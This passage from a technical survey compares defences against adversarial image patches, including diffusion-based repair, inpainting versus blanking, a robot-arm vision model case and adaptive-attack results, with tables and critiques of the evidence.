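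RLID also did less well with an object detector. On 50 street scenes from the TT100K dataset, patches covering 3% of the picture lowered YOLOv4's mAP from 0.89 to an average of 0.22, and RLID raised it only to 0.47. Chen and Wei attribute this to the larger pictures, in which the signs are small and the background is distracting. They compared RLID only with LGS in this test, saying that they knew of no patch defence for detectors, although their introduction cites one, SAC. They don't report how long RLID takes per picture.

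### DIFFender

*DIFFender* (Kang et al., 2024) used one diffusion model both to find the patch and to fill the hole. The longer version, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), also covers infrared pictures. The project began with DiffPure, which defends against faint noise by adding random noise to the whole picture and then removing it with a diffusion model. The patch survived when a little random noise was added, but adding a lot made the rest of the picture lose its structure.

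With a moderate amount of noise, however, repeated runs gave versions of the picture that agreed almost everywhere except under the patch. Wei and colleagues suggest that a patch is so unlike the model's training photographs that the model has no stable way to reconstruct it. DIFFender uses the disagreement to locate the patch:

1. Add noise to the picture, at half of the full strength.
2. Estimate the clean picture twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
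3. Do this three times and average the absolute differences.
4. Mark the pixels where the average is above a threshold, then smooth and slightly enlarge the mask.

Each estimate takes one step instead of the usual long sequence. If ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, the formula for mixing a picture with noise gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

The result is blurry, but only the differences matter. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion then runs for the full number of steps to fill the hole, guided by a second prompt such as "clean". The program can skip this slow process when it finds no patch, so most pictures in ordinary use would need only the six quick estimates. Wei and colleagues describe DIFFender as several times more efficient than DiffPure, counting steps rather than seconds.

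The diffusion model represents a prompt as a list of vectors. Wei and colleagues replace the prompt's words with 16 vectors and adjust these by gradient descent on only eight attacked pictures, leaving the model itself unchanged. In this tuning, one penalty compares the mask with the true patch, and two others compare the repaired picture with the clean one, pixel by pixel and by network features. As printed, the mask penalty is −Σ M log M̂, which is zero for a mask that covers the whole picture. The pixel penalty discourages such masks because filling a large area changes the picture.

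The results fit this explanation. Without the mask penalty, Inception v3's accuracy on clean pictures rose from 91.4% to 91.8%, but its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.3% under GDPA, an attack that chooses both the pattern and the position of the patch. Without the pixel penalty, clean accuracy fell to 88.3%.

Tuning worked better than choosing words. Clean accuracy was 87.3% with the prompts "adversarial" and "clean", 89.1% with empty prompts and 91.4% after tuning. With empty prompts, the two estimates presumably differ only in their random noise, so much of the signal that reveals the patch must come from the noise rather than the text.

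The main tests used 512 ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, with patches covering 5% of the area. This table shows accuracy under GDPA and under RHDE, which places ordinary stickers:

| Defence | Inception v3, clean | GDPA | RHDE | Swin-S, clean | GDPA | RHDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 64.8% | 39.8% | 100% | 78.1% | 51.6% |
| LGS | 87.9% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 89.8% | 82.0% | 69.1% |
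| SAC | 92.8% | 68.0% | 41.0% | 93.6% | 79.3% | 54.9% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 74.6% | 47.7% | 93.4% | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 93.8% | 82.4% | 70.3% |

DIFFender performed best under both attacks, but under GDPA it led by only 0.4 points, or about two pictures, with either classifier. Its larger leads were against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. With DIFFender, Inception v3 mislabelled about 9% of the clean pictures it had otherwise labelled correctly, slightly more than with SAC or Jedi.

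DIFFender also worked on LFW, a collection of faces, without further tuning. It raised the accuracy of the network FaceNet from 56.3% to 81.1% under GDPA and from 42.8% to 60.7% under RHDE, with no loss on clean faces. Wei and colleagues then attached printed patches to ten kinds of real object. When the objects were viewed straight on, Inception v3's accuracy was 28.9% without repair, 61.7% after repair by Jedi and 80.9% after repair by DIFFender.

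### DiffPAD

Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *DiffPAD* (2025), do without text prompts and tuning. Their system assumes that the picture contains a single square patch, and uses a standard diffusion model in five steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a quarter of its width and height, and let the model restore it to full size.
2. Subtract the restored picture from the original. The difference is usually largest on the patch, whose fine pattern the model can't rebuild.
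3. Count the pixels whose difference exceeds a threshold τ. This is the estimated area of the patch.
4. Slide a square of that area across a map of all differences above 9, and stop where it contains the most marked pixels.
5. Fill the square with the same diffusion model.

The threshold depends on the mean squared error E between the original and restored pictures:

τ = 0.066 · E + 14.90

If E is 200, τ is 28.1. If 2,500 pixels exceed τ, the program looks for a 50 × 50 pixel square, about 4% of a 256 × 256 picture. If E is below 62, the program treats the picture as clean and leaves it unchanged.

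Fu and colleagues support the formula with a theorem that an upper limit on the restoration error grows in proportion to the area of the patch. But the actual error can lie anywhere below that limit, and it also depends on the rest of the picture. Gravel, for example, loses fine detail when the picture is shrunk, even without a patch. Their experiments support the formula better. The best thresholds for sets of 25 attacked pictures rose roughly in a straight line with E, and the average IoU between the estimated square and the true patch was 80% to 87%. Both experiments used patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the picture, so they provide little evidence about other sizes.

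The fill resembles RePaint's, but DiffPAD inserts the known pixels into the model's estimate of the clean picture, x̂₀, instead of into the noisy one. With y the attacked picture and m = 1 in the hole, each step computes

x̃₀ = ((1 − m) ⊙ y + η x̂₀) / ((1 − m) + η)

This equals the model's estimate in the hole. Elsewhere it is almost exactly y because η is tiny (about a millionth when ᾱ is 0.5).

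On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the classifier ConvNeXt had the following accuracy. Fu and colleagues do not state the patch size for this test. The times are from *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD* (2025) and apply to pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | Seconds per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 77.1% | – |
| JPEG compression | 77.3% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 76.0% | not given |
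| SAC | 80.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 0.27 |
| Jedi | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 80.1% | 0.32 |
| DiffPure | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 8.59 |
| DiffPAD | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 2.45 |

DiffPAD almost eliminated the effect of AdvP and LaVAN patches on accuracy. Results were similar for the transformer Swin-V2, where DiffPAD raised accuracy under AdvP from 0.5% to 82.1% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 83.4% to 81.7%.

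However, the attacks in this test were easy to disrupt. Saving the picture as a JPEG raised accuracy under AdvP from 4.7% to 74.9%, which is 70 of the 78 points that DiffPAD gained by finding and filling the patch. DiffPure did about as well as JPEG compression, even though Wei and colleagues had found that it left patches visible. A patch can evidently stay visible and still lose its effect on the classifier, at least if the attacker did not design it to withstand this kind of processing.

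DiffPAD takes about eight times as long as Jedi, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it is too slow for real-time use. They call it more efficient than DIFFender, which by their count needs at least four rounds of diffusion per picture, compared with two for DiffPAD. This comparison seems unfair because DIFFender's locating rounds each take a single step, whereas both of DiffPAD's rounds take 20. DiffPAD also assumes one square patch, so it does not cover some known attacks, such as patterned spectacle frames.

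### Invented content and changed labels

If a patch covers the first digit of a speed limit sign and leaves only the 0 visible, a generator trained on traffic signs may draw a realistic 3 where there was an 8. The classifier would then classify the sign as the wrong limit with high confidence, and a person checking the repaired image would see nothing wrong.

Chen and Wei's results are consistent with this danger but don't establish it. After repair, accuracy averaged 81% for the stickers and 90% for AdvP and LaVAN, which choose positions at random. The stickers may have hidden the part that identifies the sign more often, leaving the network to guess it. But they may also have been harder to find, and Chen and Wei don't separate errors in the mask from errors in the fill.

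The clearest evidence of harm comes from infrared pictures. Wei and colleagues ran the original DIFFender, without adding any patch, on 128 street scenes in which the detector YOLOv3 had found the pedestrian. Afterwards, YOLOv3 missed the pedestrian in 42.2% of them. Stable Diffusion was trained mostly on ordinary photographs, so it could fill parts of an infrared scene with visible-light content.

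To prevent this, they learned a vector for the infrared style from ten infrared pictures and added it to the prompts. They also added two training penalties, one on uneven temperatures and one on errors along edges. With the penalties alone, the detector missed 22.7% of pedestrians in the clean pictures. Adding the style vector only to the prompt for locating patches reduced this to 19.5%, adding it only to the prompt for filling them reduced it to 14.8%, and adding it to both reduced it to 7.0%. The larger improvement from the filling prompt suggests that the content of the fills, and not just false alarms, was causing errors. Against one infrared attack, the adapted version reduced missed pedestrians from 84.4% to 14.8%, but a system that is rarely attacked would still miss 7% of the people it would otherwise have found.

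The researchers mainly answer the objection by training or guiding the fill towards the clean picture. Chen and Wei penalise differences in VGG19's features, and Wei and colleagues use a similar penalty when tuning prompts. With these penalties, a network can learn what usually belongs in a hole, but not which digit a particular patch has hidden. Wei and colleagues also argue that DIFFender's fills follow the distribution of clean pictures, meaning they look like real photographs, but the imaginary 3 on the speed limit sign would also look real.

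Fu and colleagues rely on the intact surroundings to preserve the meaning of the picture. They concede that DiffPAD sometimes finds a patch in a clean picture, but say that the false patches are small and that the model refills them almost identically. The few examples in their supplement support this. DiffPAD also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than two points with either classifier, which is better evidence. However, refilling a small piece of background is much easier than replacing a hidden digit. For another demonstration, Fu and colleagues had to switch to a diffusion model trained on faces. DiffPAD then repaired one attacked face twice, and the network recognised the person both times.

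Another way to avoid acting on invented content is to use the fill only as a test. *DisPatch* describes an earlier system that inpaints a picture, compares the result with the original and rejects the picture if the two differ too much. This keeps invented content out of the classifier but leaves rejected pictures unclassified. DisPatch itself, which protects object detectors, regenerates the picture with a diffusion model and then corrects the result.

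*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), a paper on detecting patches by comparing them with stored examples, argues that diffusion-based defences can perform poorly against large patches and unfamiliar attacks. DIFFender does weaken as patches grow, with Inception v3's accuracy falling from 88.3% when AdvP patches covered 5% of the picture to 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. It still did better at 15% than SAC and Jedi, which both gave about 34%. The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is more favourable, since Wei and colleagues tuned DIFFender only on AdvP and it still performed best against GDPA and RHDE. Hu and colleagues found that many infrared attacks still succeeded after repair, and they suggest combining repair with training the model itself.

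### Random erasing as a test for faint noise

Faint adversarial noise over a whole picture leaves no clean pixels to repair it from, but inpainting can still help detect the attack. In *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, Zuo and Zeng (2020) erase 10% of the pixels at random, fill them with Telea's method and classify the result. They do this 11 times with different random masks. A second, much simpler classifier then compares the 11 sets of label scores with the scores for the picture before erasure, and reports an attack if they differ sharply.

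Telea's method works far better on scattered missing pixels than on missing patches. When 10% of the pixels are missing at random, an erased pixel has a 66% chance of keeping all four direct neighbours. In a test on 1,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, erasing 5% of the pixels without filling them lowered accuracy from 100% to 35.9%. Filling them raised it to 96.6%. On attacked versions of the same pictures, erasing and filling 5% to 15% of the pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 3% and 7%.

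Zuo and Zeng explain that the altered pixels act in combination, so removing some of them spoils the effect. The attacks they used also search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so a small further change can switch the label back. In the Carlini and Wagner attack, raising a setting called κ makes the wrong label harder to reverse. Detection remained as good when κ rose from 0 to 1, the highest value in the main tests.

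| Pictures and classifier | False alarms | Carlini–Wagner attacks detected | DeepFool attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 0.9% | 99.2–99.4% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.7% | 98.9–99.3% | 95.0% |

The quality of the fill matters even for such small holes. When Zuo and Zeng replaced Telea's method with a median filter, which gives each erased pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.999 to 0.937. The whole check adds about a second per ImageNet picture, and Telea's method takes roughly a quarter of that time.

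This test would probably miss an adversarial patch, because random erasing leaves about 90% of the patch in place and Telea's method fills the gaps with the patch's own colours. Even against faint noise, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one ImageNet picture in 1,000 had been attacked, a false alarm rate of 2.7% would produce about 27 false alarms for every real one.

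## Whether filling the hole beats blanking it out

Most of the accuracy that a patch defence recovers comes from removing the patch. To find out what the fill adds, one can split the recovery into two parts, with the same mask in both:

gain from removal = accuracy with the hole blanked − accuracy under attack

gain from filling = accuracy with the hole filled − accuracy with the hole blanked

Fu and colleagues ran DiffPAD with and without its last step, so the same search for the patch led either to a blank square or to a diffusion fill:

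| Classifier and attack | No defence | Blanked | Filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt, AdvP | 4.7% | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt, LaVAN | 3.9% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Swin-V2, AdvP | 0.5% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Swin-V2, LaVAN | 0% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

Blanking out the region raised accuracy by 76 to 82 points. Filling it in instead added about 2 more points with ConvNeXt. With the transformer Swin-V2, filling added 0.9 points in one test and lost 0.7 in the other. Filling could add little because the two classifiers score only 83.9% and 83.4% on clean pictures.

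Wei and colleagues made the same comparison for DIFFender, setting the marked pixels to zero instead of filling them:

| Pictures | Inception v3, no defence | Blanked | Filled | Swin-S, no defence | Blanked | Filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 100% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| GDPA | 64.8% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| RHDE | 39.8% | 48.0% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 69.1% | 70.3% |

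Here filling gained 1.2 to 5.5 points under attack, and under GDPA it gained more than removal did. It also gained 5.1 points on clean pictures with both classifiers. Clean pictures have no patch to remove, so this gain comes entirely from repairing regions wrongly flagged as patches. If few pictures carry a patch, this may be the fill's most useful effect.

The effect was larger in a third comparison. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* describes a defence that masks areas where neighbouring pixels differ unusually sharply. In tests with ten ready-made patches, filling those areas with a trained generator raised top-3 accuracy by 16% over leaving them masked.

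### The case for blanking

Blanking takes almost no time and can't put a false digit on a road sign. *PatchZero*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, uses it as a defence. A segmentation network estimates which pixels an attacker has changed. The program widens this mask by a few pixels and paints the masked area with the average colour of the data set. Classifiers usually subtract this average before the first layer, so the painted pixels enter the network as zeros.

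Xu and colleagues also tested the mean colour with the true mask, which shows how much accuracy the flat fill itself costs. The table gives results for their Masked AutoPGD attack, which optimises a patch against the classifier alone:

| Pictures | Clean | Attacked, no defence | True mask, mean colour | PatchZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, patch covering 2% | 81.6% | 9.4% | 81.3% | 76.8% |
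| Aerial photographs, patch covering 9% | 92.9% | 1.7% | 87.2% | 85.0% |

On ImageNet, a flat fill in the right place lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so even restoring the original pixels exactly would have gained no more than that. Errors in finding the patch reduced it by 4.5 points. With the larger patches on aerial photographs, the flat fill lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and localisation errors by only 2.2, so a better fill might have helped. An object detector's average precision also fell with the true mask, from 49.2 to 43.0.

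PatchZero hardly affected clean pictures. Its detector wrongly marked about five pixels in a million on the aerial photographs, and accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell by 0.15 points. Classifying 50,000 pictures took 12 minutes with the defence and 8 without it, or about 5 milliseconds extra per picture. DiffPAD takes more than two seconds per picture.

A defender can also train the classifier to cope with blanks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) try blank masks at fixed positions on a training picture and keep the one that raises the classifier's loss most. They then search for a second mask in the same way and train the classifier on the picture with both.

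Saha and colleagues counted the ImageNet pictures that a classifier labelled correctly under every pair of masks from a set of 36, each covering about a tenth of the picture. Training with harmful masks instead of randomly placed ones raised this share from 58.1% to 62.3% for a vision transformer and from 50.9% to 56.6% for a ResNet. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about one point for the transformer and 0.3 points for the ResNet. The test is severe because two masks can hide the whole object, a problem that training cannot fix.

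Training on covered pictures seems to matter less for transformers, at least on ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* (2021) reports that this training greatly improved a ResNet's performance but improved a transformer's only slightly. Fu and colleagues similarly found that the transformer gained less from filling. They suggest that a transformer draws on the whole picture, while a convolutional network depends more on local detail.

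### How a flat block misleads a network

A network may respond to a flat block as if it were an object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet pictures and recorded how the labels changed. With half of each picture covered, many of ResNet-50's answers fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

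Using the average colour instead of black made little difference, so PatchZero's choice of colour doesn't avoid the problem. A block of zeros at the input still has edges if the pixels around it aren't zero, so it isn't neutral. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and a blurred square also lets some of the original content through.

These results probably overstate the harm from blanking one adversarial patch. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, and Jain and colleagues found a weaker effect with larger squares. Black and colleagues also used many scattered rectangles in their comparison without an attacker, in which blanking did much worse than any fill.

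A transformer can work without either a blank or a fill. It cuts a picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers called a token, so a program can leave out the tokens for the hole. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer often kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were left out this way. When the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. A ResNet can't skip part of a picture, but training it on pictures with half the squares blacked out reduced its bias considerably.

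### Tasks in which the fill matters more

Blanking does far more damage in semantic segmentation, where a network has to label every pixel, including those in the hole. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a test on 200 pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes. The researchers made several copies of each picture and covered a different vertical strip in each copy. The segmentation network labelled 21.2% of pixels correctly in both the original and every copy when the strips were black, and 62.9% when an inpainting network called ZITS filled them. It usually labelled large black areas as wall.

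A harsher version of the test, in which each mask hid roughly four fifths of the picture, also compared two inpainting networks. The share of pixels that passed was 18.6% when the hidden area was filled with black, 32.1% with an older network called GIN and 47.1% with ZITS. Better fills therefore helped, but the gains levelled off. When the researchers compared ZITS with LaMa, using another segmentation network, the shares were nearly equal, at 46.2% and 46.0%.

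The benefit of filling the hole is clearest for traffic-sign classifiers. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei replaced their network's fill with black. Under the AdvP attack, accuracy was 45.1% without a defence, 73.9% with the region blacked out and 92.9% with it filled, a gain of 19 points over blacking out. A patch covering 5% of these pictures can hide much of what distinguishes one sign from another. The inpainting network had also trained on the same 43 kinds of sign, which narrowed the range of possible fills. A general-purpose inpainting network might improve accuracy less.

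A bachelor's thesis from Munich, *Reconstructing images after adversarial patch removal* (Ben Ayed, 2022), adds minor evidence for filling. It tested whether filling improves on masking and whether better inpainting gives better classification, using one data set for face detection and one for autonomous driving. The abstract reports that the results supported both hypotheses but gives no effect sizes. The second hypothesis also depends on how inpainting quality is measured, because SSIM and PSNR predicted accuracy poorly in the tests without an attacker.

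### A robot arm and nine treatments

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several treatments for protecting OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera picture and a written instruction and produces the next movement of a robot arm. The tests used 40 simulated tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The attacker's patch measured 50 × 50 pixels and stayed in one place in the camera picture, always over background.

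RECLAIM looks for regions that persistently hold the model's attention and discounts those occupied by the arm and gripper. It then tries nine treatments on each suspicious region, including flat grey, partial grey, blurring, median filters and Telea's method with a radius of 3 pixels. It selects the treatment that draws the most attention away from the region and leaves the model most certain of its next movement. It keeps this treatment for up to 20 steps before running another full search.

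| Defence | Tasks completed | Mask overlap (IoU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| RECLAIM, grey only | 37.50% | 32.04% |
| PAD, black fill | 40.83% | 37.69% |
| RECLAIM, Telea only | 47.92% | 49.36% |
| RECLAIM, all nine treatments | 52.92% | 50.83% |

Telea's method appears to beat filling the hole with grey by 10 points, but the fill wasn't the only difference between the two versions. The grey version also used a different rule for when to apply and keep a treatment, and its masks overlapped the patch less. Overlap counts as zero at any step where the program does nothing, so the grey version may have left the patch uncovered more often.

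The grey version also didn't fully blank the patch, because it mixed 80% grey with 20% of the original pixels. If the grey value is 127, a white pixel in the patch becomes 153 and a black one becomes 102, so a faint copy of the attacker's pattern remains.

The fill can also affect later masks. If a poor fill causes a wrong movement, the next camera picture is different and the program has to search a different scene. Some of the difference in overlap may therefore come from the fill, but the experiment can't show how much.

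Another of Zhu and colleagues' tests gives better evidence about filling the patch with grey. To check whether any square in the picture would disturb the robot, they replaced the adversarial patch with a plain grey square and ran the model without a defence. It completed 67.92% of the tasks, compared with 68.75% with no patch or square. A defence that found the patch perfectly and painted it grey would produce the same picture, so for these patches a perfect fill could have gained only about one point over perfectly placed grey. Most of the 10-point difference between the two versions must come from imperfect masks, the timing rule or the leftover pattern.

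Telea's method may still work better than grey when masks are imperfect. If a mask covers clean background, Telea's method restores something close to the original, while grey leaves a block. The gain Wei and colleagues measured on clean pictures is consistent with this.

Comparing Telea alone with all nine treatments is fairer, because both used the same timing rules and had about equally good masks. Choosing among treatments gained 5 percentage points, or 12 of 240 runs, a difference small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

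### LaMa and the cost of each step

Zhu and colleagues also ran APEX, which fills its masks with LaMa, but only on the Object and Goal suites:

| Defence | Object | Goal | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX, LaMa fill | 41.67% | 53.33% | 47.50% |
| RECLAIM, grey only | 48.33% | 53.33% | 50.83% |
| PAD, black fill | 61.67% | 56.67% | 59.17% |
| RECLAIM, Telea only | 71.67% | 46.67% | 59.17% |
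| RECLAIM, all nine treatments | 70.00% | 65.00% | 67.50% |

Telea-only beat APEX by almost 12 points on the two suites where both were tested. Their reported averages are closer, at 47.92% and 47.50%, because Telea-only's also includes two harder suites. The gap doesn't show that Telea's fills are better than LaMa's, because APEX's masks had an overlap of only 30%. On the Goal suite, grey did better than Telea's method despite having worse masks overall, but by only 4 of 60 runs.

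RECLAIM took 549 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 265 without a defence, 2,420 for PAD and 6,264 for APEX. Most of the time saved comes from searching less often. A full RECLAIM search takes 5.9 seconds, and the steps between searches take about as long as they do without a defence. A simulated robot can wait for the search to finish, but a real one would have to pause for about six seconds or act on an outdated treatment.

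The full system also reduces performance when there is no attack, lowering the share of tasks completed on the Long suite from 50% to 30%. With a second robot model, NORA, which the patch disrupted less, the system raised success under attack only from 37.08% to 40.12%.

### Background and object

What a fill needs to do depends on what the patch covers. Over background, it only has to avoid leading the model to a wrong answer. If the patch covered part of the table beside the cup that a robot should pick up, a smear of table colour from Telea's method is enough, and so is a grey square if the model tolerates one.

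If the patch covers the cup's handle, the model has lost information that neither a grey fill nor Telea's method can restore, and a smooth blur could even hide that something is missing. A trained network might restore the handle or draw it on the wrong side.

Hayes's results with the true mask fit this account. Telea's method did worst after some of the universal patches, which could land on the main object. Xu and colleagues also list patches on top of the main object as a common failure case for PatchZero, even when the detector finds the patch correctly. Zhu and colleagues placed their patches only over background, so their results don't show how Telea's method performs when the patch hides the object.

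### A test with identical masks

A controlled test would use the same masks with every fill: black, the mean colour, Telea's method, LaMa and a diffusion model. The diffusion model should fill each hole several times, because its results vary. The classifiers should include a convolutional network and a transformer, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on blanked pictures. For the transformers, the test could also leave out the tokens for the masked areas.

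The first part of the test needs no attack, because the attacker's pattern can't affect the repaired picture if the mask covers the whole patch. Researchers could cut holes in clean pictures, varying their size and placing half of them over the object and half over background. (Chen and Wei's network is an exception and would need real patches.)

The second part would use masks from a real detector on attacked and clean pictures, including masks that miss a strip of the patch and masks that cover a harmless logo. These masks would show which fills spread leftover patch pixels and which do the least damage after a false alarm.

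Because every fill gets the same pictures, the analysis can compare them picture by picture. Let b be the number of pictures that the classifier gets right only with the fill, c the number it gets right only with the blank, and n the total:

gain from filling = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 1,000 pictures, b = 40 and c = 20, the gain is 2 points with a standard error of 0.8. Fu and colleagues' gains of about 2 points on ConvNeXt could be real by this measure, but they don't report b and c.

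For the robot, the simplest version would extend the grey-square test by putting a Telea or LaMa fill in the same position at every step, computed from the camera picture with the true mask. Wrong movements would still change the scene but could no longer change the mask. Repeating the test with patches over the objects the robot has to handle would show whether the choice of fill matters more there.

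## Attackers who know the defence, and defences with a guarantee

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker optimised the patch against an undefended model, and the defence only had to handle the finished patch. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and searches for a patch that works despite it.

What a defender needs to know is how often the system would be right against the worst patch that anyone could make. Chiang and colleagues define this as

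robust accuracy = average over x of [ min over p and l of 1{ f(A(x, p, l)) = y } ]

Here f is the classifier together with its defence, A pastes the pattern p into the picture x at location l, and y is the correct label. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a picture counts only if no permitted patch can make the classifier mislabel it. Because no experiment can try every patch, accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

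Attackers find patterns by following gradients, and a repair can interrupt the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a program masks a region whenever its suspicion score is above 0.5. If a small change to the patch lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.79, the mask still covers the patch and the output stays the same. The gradient is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from it, but a pattern that scored 0.49 would still escape the mask. A diffusion model also makes the search difficult, because the gradient has to pass through many runs of a network, with random noise added along the way. Chiang and colleagues build on 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which showed how attackers can get around such obstacles, for instance by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the defence.

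### Two early defences, tested again

Chiang and colleagues applied this thinking to Hayes's blind defence and to LGS, which darkens strong edges. They used ImageNet pictures and, as in the original tests, placed patches only in the corners.

| Defence | Attacker | Patch 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LGS | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Allows for the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
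| Hayes, blind | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Hayes, blind | Allows for the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues defeated the blind defence with a compact square of altered pixels, which is closer to what a sticker could do than the scattered pixels Hayes had used. Their result for LGS was more surprising, because its developers had reported that it withstood an attack based on a smooth approximation. On the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, with a 5 × 5 patch that could appear anywhere, LGS fell from 22.1% to 0.5% and Hayes's defence from 59.3% to 15.6%.

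### Adaptive attacks on newer repairs

Almost any processing can look like a defence against a fixed patch. In Fu et al.'s fixed-patch test, for example, JPEG compression undid most of the damage from AdvP patches. But when Kang et al. let the attacker account for the compression, Inception v3 labelled only 0.4% of the pictures correctly.

Kang et al. ran adaptive versions of AdvP and LaVAN against several patch defences, using pictures that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. DIFFender's output varies from run to run, so they also averaged the attacker's gradients over several runs. Fu et al. later added DiffPAD to the comparison and copied the figures for the other defences from Kang et al.

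| Defence | Inception v3, AdvP | Inception v3, LaVAN | Swin-S, AdvP | Swin-S, LaVAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Hayes, blind | 1.2% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| DiffPure | 10.5% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 26.2% |
| LGS | 55.5% | 50.4% | 65.6% | 59.8% |
| Jedi | 67.6% | 20.3% | 89.1% | 12.1% |
| SAC | 84.2% | 65.2% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| DIFFender | 88.3% | 71.9% | 94.5% | 85.9% |
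| DiffPAD | 90.0% | 88.3% | – | – |

Jedi's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. Kang et al. suggest that its autoencoder learned one style of patch and doesn't generalise well. DIFFender did better throughout. Blanking the marked region instead of filling it lowered DIFFender's accuracy by 2.3 to 5.1 points in the four tests. DIFFender was less effective with ResNet-50, whose accuracy under LaVAN was 55.9%.

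The high scores in this table may be due to weak attacks. With LGS as the defence, Inception v3 kept 55.5% accuracy here against patches covering 5% of the picture, whereas Chiang and colleagues reduced the same network, also defended by LGS, to 3% with patches covering only 4%. Different settings for LGS might explain part of this gap, but probably not all. If a much stronger attack on LGS was possible, the same may be true of the other defences.

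One of DIFFender's results also suggests a weak attack. Swin-S classified 94.5% of the pictures correctly under AdvP and 93.8% of the clean ones. An attacker can always use the original pixels as the patch, so the worst possible patch can't leave accuracy above the clean level. The difference is only about four pictures and may come from DIFFender's randomness, but the attack evidently didn't lower accuracy.

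The same standard weakens Chen and Wei's claim, in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, that their network has excellent robustness to adaptive attacks. In their adaptive test on traffic signs, LGS lost only about seven points.

DiffPAD's lead over DIFFender was small under AdvP but 16 points under LaVAN, which Fu and colleagues attribute to more exact localisation. However, they ran the adaptive attacks for 100 steps, compared with 500 for their fixed patches, even though adaptive attacks are harder to optimise.

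### Three attacks on APEX

Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three adaptive attacks. The first is designed to suppress the low-confidence boxes that APEX searches, and the second makes the patch statistically more like its surroundings. The main text describes the third as disturbing the boundary heatmap, but the appendix describes it as a combination of the first two. If the appendix is correct, none of the three attacks targeted the boundary heatmap.

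In all three tests, APEX restored the detector's average precision to slightly below the level it reached with ordinary patches. Wang and colleagues show these results only as curves. They claim "partial robustness", arguing that an attacker can weaken a patch's unusual statistics but can't remove them entirely. This is plausible, but an attacker only has to push them below APEX's thresholds. The second attack also compared only the average and spread of the colours, a rough substitute for the mutual information that APEX computes.

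Wang and colleagues add that adaptive patches take longer to make, at up to 50 seconds per training round instead of 18. Over the 500 rounds they used, that is up to about seven hours instead of two and a half. The extra time would hardly deter an attacker who can print the same patch many times.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences, two of which have a guarantee, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Their dataset has 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch, made by 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. The table shows average precision for detecting people under fixed patches, then their conclusions from adaptive attacks, which they report only in a chart. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images, and NAPGuard is a detector trained on patches.

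| Defence | Mean | Lowest | Under adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | Affected |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | Fairly easy to bypass |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less affected than NutNet |

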